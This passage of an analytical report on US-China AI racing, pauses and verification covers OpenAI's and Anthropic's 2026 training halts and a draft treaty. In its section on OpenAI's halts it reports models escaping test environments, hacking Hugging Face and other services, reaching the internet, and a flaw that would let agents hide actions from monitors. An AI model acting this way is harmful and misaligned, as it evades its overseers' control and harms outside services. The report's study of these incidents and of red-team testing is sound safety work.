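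Rendall and colleagues doubted that the threat would work. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either of them bombing the other's data centres over work that looks harmless. They allowed that a government might take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, and compared this with the risks the United States ran in the Cuban missile crisis. But AI systems are much harder to count than missiles, and tests of their abilities are imprecise. A state may not know when its rival's AI has become dangerous enough to attack, and the rival may not know how much progress would provoke an attack. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, gives the two countries a further reason to fight.

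Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, and recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". This pressure makes deterrence necessary. An official who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction sets C at zero and, with these payoffs, will race.

### Where the models are weakest

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma usually depends on the parties expecting to meet repeatedly, so that each could punish the other for breaking a promise. The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* objects that a race to superintelligence ends once someone becomes so capable that the others can never catch up, and after that nobody can punish the winner for cheating. Nuclear deterrence does not have this problem, because everyone would know of a nuclear attack within minutes and could retaliate. But a state might reach that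 level of AI capability in secret, through research that looks like ordinary work until it succeeds.

This objection is strong if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, where only the fear of later punishment would stop a state from cheating. It is much weaker in the stag hunt, where a state that expects its rival to pause gains nothing by cheating. A reader of the post made a similar point, replying that if AI escapes human control, the cheat loses too. The writer answered that the states most likely to cheat would be the reckless ones that do not believe this. That is fair, but it makes the objection depend on what leaders believe about the danger.

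The same writer argues that uncertainty favours racing. Suppose a state cannot estimate how likely its rival is to cheat, and so chooses the action it would regret least in the worst case. If it pauses, it might end up permanently subordinate, whereas if it cheats and is caught, it suffers sanctions or military strikes, which are bad but limited. This comparison leaves out the chance that a successful cheat causes a catastrophe. In the example, a state that races against a pausing rival does worse than it could have by 0.135C − 0.265, while one that pauses against a racing rival does worse by 0.325 − 0.015C. The first figure is larger once C is above about 4, so above that level a state following the writer's rule would pause.

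A more basic weakness is that nobody has measured the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 of them, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on this scale. The worry is common, but the answers don't establish 15% in particular, and the thresholds depend heavily on that figure. If racing carried a 5% risk, the thresholds in the example would be about 8 and 75 instead of 2 and 22.

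The assumption that a pause removes all risk matters just as much. If a pause only cut the risk from 15% to 10%, the thresholds would be 7 and 67. The assumption also concerns a particular kind of pause, because a state that pauses in the model can still win the prize, whereas nobody could win it under a permanent ban.

Leaders may also disagree about C, which Roussel and colleagues assume to be the same for both states. Suppose one president sets C at 1 and the other at 10. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would gladly pause if the first did, but will race if the first races, because 10 is below 22. A single leader who thinks little of the danger is therefore enough to keep both countries racing, unless the other sets C above 22.

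### Companies are not states

One difference between the situations of companies and governments is that there are more companies. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. They also mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of many parties can go ahead, so the least cautious decides for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would build it is 65%, compared with 19% for two developers.

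The example counts only the prize at the end, but a company also earns money while it races, so the example understates what the company gives up by pausing. A catastrophe would also do most of its damage to people who own no shares in the company that caused it. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the company's founders and investors might well die with everyone else. But a disaster that spared them could ruin millions of others and still cost the company no more than it owns. For these reasons, a company may have a lower C than its government.

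A legislature can punish companies that cheat, but states have no such remedy against each other. Yet an American law would not remove companies' fear of Chinese competitors. That competition has grown strong, according to an opinion piece in The Brussels Times. American models handled about 70% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, but closer to 30% a year later. These figures cover only one service and measure use rather than revenue, and American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market. Even so, the drop helps explain why they would regard a slowdown that bound only them as a handicap.

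### What Washington and Beijing said in late 2026

The White House publicly refused to slow down. On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Donald Trump played down calls for his government to intervene and said "whoever wins AI, wins". At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

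If Trump meant what he said, he sees a valuable prize and little danger. In the example, that makes racing the best choice whatever China does, even if the two countries trusted each other more. However, a government that hopes for good terms has a reason to sound unwilling to make a deal, so his speeches are weak evidence of what he would accept.

Beijing objected to the terms of Amodei's proposed slowdown. In his essay, he called for cooperation with China, but he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's Foreign Ministry replied that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In *Beijing hits back at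 calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute.

The unequal race described earlier helps to explain this reaction. If both states pause in that race, the follower has only a 12% chance of winning, compared with 50% if the two were equal. A slowdown that preserved the American lead would suit the United States much better than China, and tighter chip controls would make the terms worse for China. The Brussels Times added that China was expanding its electricity capacity much faster than the United States and seemed to be closing the gap in models, so it would be accepting a limit just as its advantages became clearer.

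Whether China is racing towards superintelligence is disputed. Rendall and colleagues saw no clear sign of it in China's public statements or actions, and quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that Americans had constructed the story of a race almost entirely by themselves. They warned that the story could still provoke China into racing. But in 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, and in September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless. Both developments suggest that Chinese companies want powerful AI, but neither shows that the Chinese state is determined to get superintelligence first.

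American policy had also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues pointed out in October that the US government had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a country would not do if it thought everything depended on winning. In November the Commerce Department tightened them again and restricted the overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

### The dialogue between them

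The two governments did agree to talk. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts from late September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which China's State Council called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both texts, the governments promised another exchange in the autumn and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither of the quoted passages mentions slowing down.

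Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out what he expected of the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to share good practice in testing advanced models before their release. If each country is willing to pause as long as the other does, such talks could make a joint pause more likely by helping each understand what the other fears and intends. They would help less if either government preferred to race regardless.

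When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent announced the agreement in a television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that competition between the two countries would not affect it, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. No written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries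 should work together to keep AI under human control.

The understanding deals with one danger of a race, that commanders will hand decisions to machines in order to act faster. It does not limit how capable either country's models may become. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Companies, politicians and the public

Company leaders were divided over Amodei's call for pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, resisted it. The Brussels Times saw commercial interests as well as principles behind the split. A slowdown that also bound China would preserve the American lead for as long as it was in force, while a chipmaker would have little to gain from slower growth in demand. Commercial interests don't explain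 every position, though. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the deterrence proposal and was by now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November warning that humans might not keep control of a superintelligence far beyond them. He called for researchers to leave the "default path".

Some politicians wanted to go further than the companies. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded to Wang's essay by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed pacing in September. Her support would matter more if Europe trained more of the leading models.

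Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that this fear would make a joint moratorium more stable. Their evidence about governments comes mainly from steps taken in 2023 and 2024, such as President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the founding of national safety institutes. This evidence is out of date for the United States. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

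Surveys of Americans show widespread unease. In 2023, 43% of respondents to a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and about 60% supported the proposed six-month pause. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same year, 61% thought that AI threatened humanity. Polling for the Future of Life Institute in 2025 found that 64% wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe and controllable, a policy the Institute campaigns for. Roussel and colleagues treat the Reuters/Ipsos result as support for the Institute's figure, but that poll measured belief in a danger, not support for a prohibition.

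In 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll found that roughly two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres, and The Brussels Times reported that local opposition had blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter. Many of the objectors were worried about their electricity bills. Their opposition may slow the growth of compute without any agreement with China, even if they have never worried about superintelligence.

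## What happens when one developer or country stops

In the example of two racing states, the one-in-ten chance of winning after pausing alone was an assumption. How much a leader actually loses by pausing alone depends on how far behind the rival is and how quickly it catches up during the pause.

### How a follower catches up

Gan works this out as part of a larger model of how long an agreed pause could last. A follower gains on the leading country through its own research and through diffusion. Each month,

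follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. A follower far behind has a lot to copy, and one close behind has little. Once it draws level, it has only its own research.

If the leader halts, the follower's own research closes the same amount of the gap every month, while diffusion closes a share of whatever is left. With own research at a steady pace a, and a gap of G at the moment of the halt, the follower draws level after

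T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG / a.

The ratio u compares how much the follower was gaining from diffusion with how much it was gaining from its own research. The table applies the formula to a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, as in Gan's main scenario. With the gap set at 100 units, those two figures give a δ of 13.3% and mean that the follower's own research adds 3.4 units a month.

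| Months since the leader halted | Gap left | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

After the leader halts, the follower takes more than six months to close the 100-unit gap. It was advancing by 16.7 units a month at the time of the halt, which would close the gap in six months, but it can't keep up that pace because most of it came from copying. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests, and the more the follower relied on copying, the longer it takes to catch up.

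In Gan's full model, the follower's research speeds up as its compute grows and its AI models improve. Diffusion from the leader closes 10.6% of the gap between them each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used them as scenario inputs rather than estimates. Gan then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the simpler version, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would imply that diffusion supplied 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%.

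A more self-reliant follower catches up much sooner. In the full model, a follower that is still six months behind but keeps pace entirely through its own research needs only six months to catch up. If it also has as much compute as the leader, it needs 4.4 months, which is less than its lag because it can make the same progress with more compute than the leader had six months earlier. The 12-month figure would therefore be a poor guide to a race between two well-equipped American companies, and possibly to one between the United States and China if China had closed the gap in chips.

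A leader can also slow down without halting. In the model, its lead shrinks but never disappears as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, the follower alone manages only 13% of the leader's full pace, so a leader that normally puts half its compute into capability research could cut that share to just under 1% and stay ahead. If it cut the share to 0.5% and put a quarter of its compute into safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. If the follower is this dependent on the leader, a country has little reason to fear even a drastic slowdown. But nobody has measured that dependence, and both the low minimum pace and the long catch-up time result from assuming it.

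A leader that pauses and is overtaken can still finish first. Gan considers a leader that stops training more capable models for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower passes it, but then has nobody to copy and slows to the pace of its own research. The leader's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, and after it restarts it is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. This result depends on the leader buying chips throughout the three-year pause, which investors might not pay for. The follower might also do something decisive with its temporary lead.

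A leader could gain more time by making its work harder to copy. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for restricting its chips, lengthens it to 13.5. However, the equation assumes diffusion is slow and steady, but a thief who stole a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could close most of the gap in a day.

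### What a few weeks are worth

How much this matters in practice depends on how far ahead the leaders are. Amodei estimates that leads between American companies are usually no more than a few months and that their lead over Chinese companies is six to twelve months, but he is an executive arguing that his own company has made a sacrifice. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than that, especially if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier itself. That distinction between catching up and advancing the frontier fits Gan's model, in which a follower can close most of a gap quickly but still make slow progress at the frontier.

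The diffusion of AI capabilities may also be weakening. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, RogerDearnaley suggested that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind. He thought this was because Anthropic and OpenAI had made it significantly harder to use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If he is right, Chinese developers depended heavily on American models, and they would take longer to catch up with a paused American leader than its raw lead suggests.

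One measure of a pause is how much the length of tasks that models can complete would have grown in that time. If that length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks. A developer that stopped all progress for six weeks would have a model able to do ten-hour tasks when it could have had one able to do thirteen-hour tasks. At that rate, a three-month lead corresponds to a factor of 1.7, a six-month lead to 2.8 and a twelve-month lead to 8. A six-week pause would therefore use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth of a year's lead over a Chinese one.

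A developer that pauses also gives up more progress per week when progress is faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. According to WPXI, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, stopping for six weeks gives up about as much progress as stopping for twelve would have in 2025. Tech Trenches adds that METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

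Diffusion also affects whether the loss is permanent. In the simple version of Gan's model, a leader that is 100 units ahead and halts completely for six weeks ends up 79 units ahead. If it then resumes its old pace, the gap grows back towards 100, because a closer follower has less to copy, and the leader recovers half of what it lost in about five months. Against a rival that relies on its own research, it recovers nothing unless it speeds up. A short pause should therefore reduce a company's lead over its nearest domestic competitor more than its lead over an imitator abroad.

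### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026, both times after its models escaped the environments meant to contain them. In July, some models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Immediately after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code and reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) for its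 latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

OpenAI paused work partly because of the attack and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. Many Astra projects stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and the pause did not apply to products already on sale.

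Some of the slowdown outlasted the two weeks. OpenAI now required automated monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools for all its more capable models. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A permanent requirement like this may slow a company more than a two-week halt, although it attracts less attention.

The next halt came in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, so a rival that wanted to match the pause would not have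 known for three weeks that it had ended.

OpenAI used the halt to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. They got out of their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses and had found no route out that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. These discoveries are good evidence that even a very short halt can be useful, and that the systems OpenAI had been training in were not secure.

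Outsiders could check some of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that during a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several further weaknesses. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reviewing OpenAI's defences also does not verify that training had stopped.

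Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two days into the halt. Anthropic must have trained the model earlier, so the release shows that a competitor's products keep arriving while a company pauses, but not that Anthropic took advantage of the pause. To speed up in response, a competitor would need time to redirect staff and chips, train a model and test it. Neither of OpenAI's halts lasted long enough to reveal much about the offset rate.

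OpenAI has also withheld finished models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said needed more time to meet its safety standards (*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI, 18 November 2026). Holding back a release costs sales and keeps a risky system away from the public, but it does not undo the training. A developer may still learn from the model or use it internally, which OpenAI treats as a separate stage with its own safety review. OpenAI named two of its own bodies as reviewers of such decisions, a Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board.

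The two training halts lasted 25 days in total. Even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for that long, the tasks its models could complete would have been shorter by a factor of only about 1.15. The halts show that a leading company can interrupt its most valuable training and restart it within weeks. But OpenAI was dealing with breaches that endangered its own business, and a company that stops for that reason may not be willing to stop because of a long-run risk to everyone else.

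### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay is closer to a test of that willingness, because Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that it would postpone pretraining further if necessary. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

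Along with the delay, Anthropic changed what some of its staff were working on. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. RogerDearnaley counted the transfer of researchers as a sacrifice in itself. The transfer probably slows the company more than the later start date does, because researchers can use a delay in pretraining to improve the methods they will use in January.

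Much of this work would also make Anthropic harder to copy, because better protection for its weights and algorithms reduces what rivals can steal or learn. The company might therefore end the delay with a more secure lead, even if it is slightly smaller. That makes the delay more attractive to Anthropic, so accepting it would be weaker evidence that the company would accept a pause without that benefit.

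Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it held some newer models back from general release until it had better ways to detect misuse. Customers would not have noticed a pause in November. The effect of delaying a training run should appear only when the resulting model would have gone on sale, and by then it will be hard to say how much of any gap was due to those six weeks.

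Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay either. Tech Trenches pointed out that outsiders had not seen the original November date and would not see the day training began, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. On LessWrong, a reader called Archimedes asked whether the company might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that it would be egregious to use such a public statement as cover for racing ahead, and that somebody would blow the whistle.

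Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing is better evidence of the delay than Amodei's word. In it, the company had disclosed on 26 October that it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Even Tech Trenches thought there had been a real change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus supports the claim that Anthropic changed its plans, but it can't show how much progress the company gave up.

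Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's essay, but this is weak evidence that investors thought the delay was harmless. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay, and Tech Trenches noted that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy.

The timing of the halts also makes it hard to learn what happens when one developer stops. OpenAI lost time in August and September, and Anthropic began its delay soon afterwards. RogerDearnaley thought the two companies had slowed by about the same amount. If so, neither may have gained much on the other, and the year was more like an accidental joint slowdown.

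### Whether restraint spreads

Anthropic has long claimed that its restraint influences other companies as well as delaying its own models. In what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes others to adopt it. His main evidence comes from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

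Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic's progress pushes its rivals to compete on both superintelligence and safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices woefully inadequate. He also suspects that job candidates mention a safety practice partly to show Anthropic that they would fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

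Amodei says, though, that the Race to the Top still works to some extent when a company is behind, but less powerfully. That weakens the argument that a safety-minded company must never fall back. If Anthropic paused and slipped to second place, it would lose some of its influence, but it would also do less to speed up the field. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that can't be settled with Amodei's recruitment stories.

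In at least one clear case, a practice has spread from one developer to another. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Mowshowitz praised both promises but found that neither company had fully kept them, because each has trade secrets to protect and giving outsiders full access is expensive and annoying.

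OpenAI's pauses are much weaker evidence for the Race to the Top. The August halt came before Amodei's first essay on pacing, and OpenAI attributed it to the attack on Hugging Face and to Astra's hacking ability. The September halt followed another escape. But Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a call for limits on superintelligence on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They asked every frontier laboratory to commit to forgoing superintelligence rather than losing control of it. Tech Trenches noted that they proposed no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

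Anthropic's experience also weakens the claim that restraint only makes a company lose its lead. Its four-month delay in releasing Mythos used up a large part of its advantage, by Amodei's account, yet in November it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. Losing some of its lead evidently did not ruin a company with strong products and willing investors. It might have ruined a smaller one, and a year-long pause would be different from any that OpenAI or Anthropic has tried.

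Safety practices probably spread more easily when they take little time. A competitor can admit evaluators or publish a risk report without falling behind, and doing so may attract recruits. Copying a pause means giving up progress while others catch up, so one company's example is less likely to be enough. If a rival with no security breach of its own to repair postponed a training run because Anthropic had postponed one, that would be much better evidence for the Race to the Top than another promise matching Anthropic's.

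## Whether an agreed halt could be checked, and for how long

Outsiders could confirm Anthropic's six-week delay only because the company had described it in a legal filing. Two rival governments that agreed to stop for years would want much better evidence, and early enough to act on it. Verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, is easier for frontier training than for most computing because training needs so many rare and conspicuous machines. That could change within a few years if chips and training methods keep improving, so a longer halt has to restrict more.

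### What inspectors can see

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence and explained how governments could check compliance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their plan depends on how few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. One company, ASML, makes the lithography machines those plants need. China is building its own supply chain, but inspectors could still count most new chips as they left a few factories.

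Large data centres are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, the chip that Scher and colleagues use as a unit, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the buildings, the substations and the waste heat. Inspectors can compare those images with sales records and electricity data, and interview the technicians who build and run the data centres.

Smaller sites are harder to find. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to perform 10^24 floating-point operations, the limit in the MIRI draft. Developers measure the size of a training run by counting these calculations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as many as the limit.

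| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach the limit | Prospects of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very good |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly poor |
| 16 | 2 years | Worse still |

Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are hard to police because they could pass the limit within weeks or months and satellites might miss them. Inspectors would depend on sales records and on people willing to talk, and the records already have gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. But the researchers deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, so a cluster that crossed it would still be a long way from superintelligence.

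Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so linking the chips with slow cables would prevent training but still let finished models run. Inspectors can measure power, heat and network traffic, and can rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results match. Monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace visits, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good versions are two to five years away. Until then, the chips would have to stay off unless someone was on site.

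### What wears the monitoring away

Better algorithms do the most to make a halt harder to check over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today (an invented number). At that rate, it would take about 3,700 chips after three years, 1,200 after four, 400 after five and 15 after eight. Satellites would probably be enough to find the training site for the first three years. After four, detection would be uncertain, and after eight, a wealthy hobbyist could own the equipment.

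Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Governments would have time to lower their limits if improvement were steady, but they might get almost no warning of a jump like that.

Improvements in chips also make a halt harder to check. More efficient chips do the same work with less electricity, which makes a data centre less conspicuous. New ways of making chips could end the dependence on a few factories. Frontier developers currently keep most of the chips for a training run close together. If they learned to spread the work over many small sites, inspectors would no longer have one large building to look for.

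A halt would also be harder to check once dangerous models exist, because it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether someone is using an old one for forbidden work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not yet good enough at such research for this to matter much. That becomes less reassuring the longer governments wait, and inspectors would eventually have to look into the everyday use of AI as well as its training.

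### The MIRI draft

The draft agreement starts with the United States and China. Each would hold a veto on an Executive Council, and a technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change the limits immediately for up to thirty days. Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because only members could buy and use AI chips, under supervision. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up if both countries paused without binding anyone else. They also admit that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to sign.

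The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Banned |

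Under the draft agreement, anyone with more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. They can perform 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so people with that many or fewer could do modest work unsupervised but could not easily do anything the draft forbids. Within 120 days, each country would register the location, type and serial numbers of the chips in all larger clusters, then update the register every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing models for customers.

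The restrictions on research cover four subjects: better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI, training outside monitored sites, the manufacture of AI chips, and their design. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in organisations that seemed risky. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and think that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development.

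A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council agreed, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious but would not reveal what was in the building. The draft partly makes up for this by having each of the two run its own intelligence effort and promise not to interfere with the other's satellites, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The two countries would therefore depend on spies and informants for much of the checking that inspectors do elsewhere.

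A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order closer monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips, and the other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. The same threat would also apply to countries that never joined and to those that left, which would first have to give a year's notice and surrender their chip clusters. Such a threat might work on a small state, but between the United States and China it is no more believable than the threats of sabotage that Rendall and colleagues doubted.

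Scher and colleagues describe adopting all this in stages, beginning with joint declarations, secure channels between officials and voluntary disclosure of data centres, and reaching binding limits only later. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 belongs to the early stages. The halt itself might last decades, until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and governments had controls against misuse.

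### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a less restrictive plan called *AI 2040*. The group offers this detailed scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030, by ten years. As Gan summarises the plan, they agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, all training takes place in audited clusters, and researchers have to work in the open.

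According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that avoiding the risks was necessary for anyone to enjoy the abundance AI might bring. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* compares the group's proposal with a complete and permanent pause, called Plan S. Plan A is closer to an arms-control deal, under which research on aligning and controlling AI would continue to advance. In *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor to the project called the joint regulatory regime the plan's "linchpin".

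Plan A differs from the MIRI draft most in when it would halt AI development. Scher and colleagues want to halt before AI can automate AI research, so that inspectors need to watch little besides training. Under Plan A, the two countries would already have models as good as the best human scientists when the pause began. For five years, each would have to make sure that the other was not using those models to design better ones. But governments would have had six years to practise inspections before so much depended on them.

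### How long an agreement would hold

Gan treats Plan A as a test case and asks how long two countries would keep such an agreement. He reuses his earlier figures, in which the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, but now both countries pause and either might secretly resume work. Each country faces four possible outcomes.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
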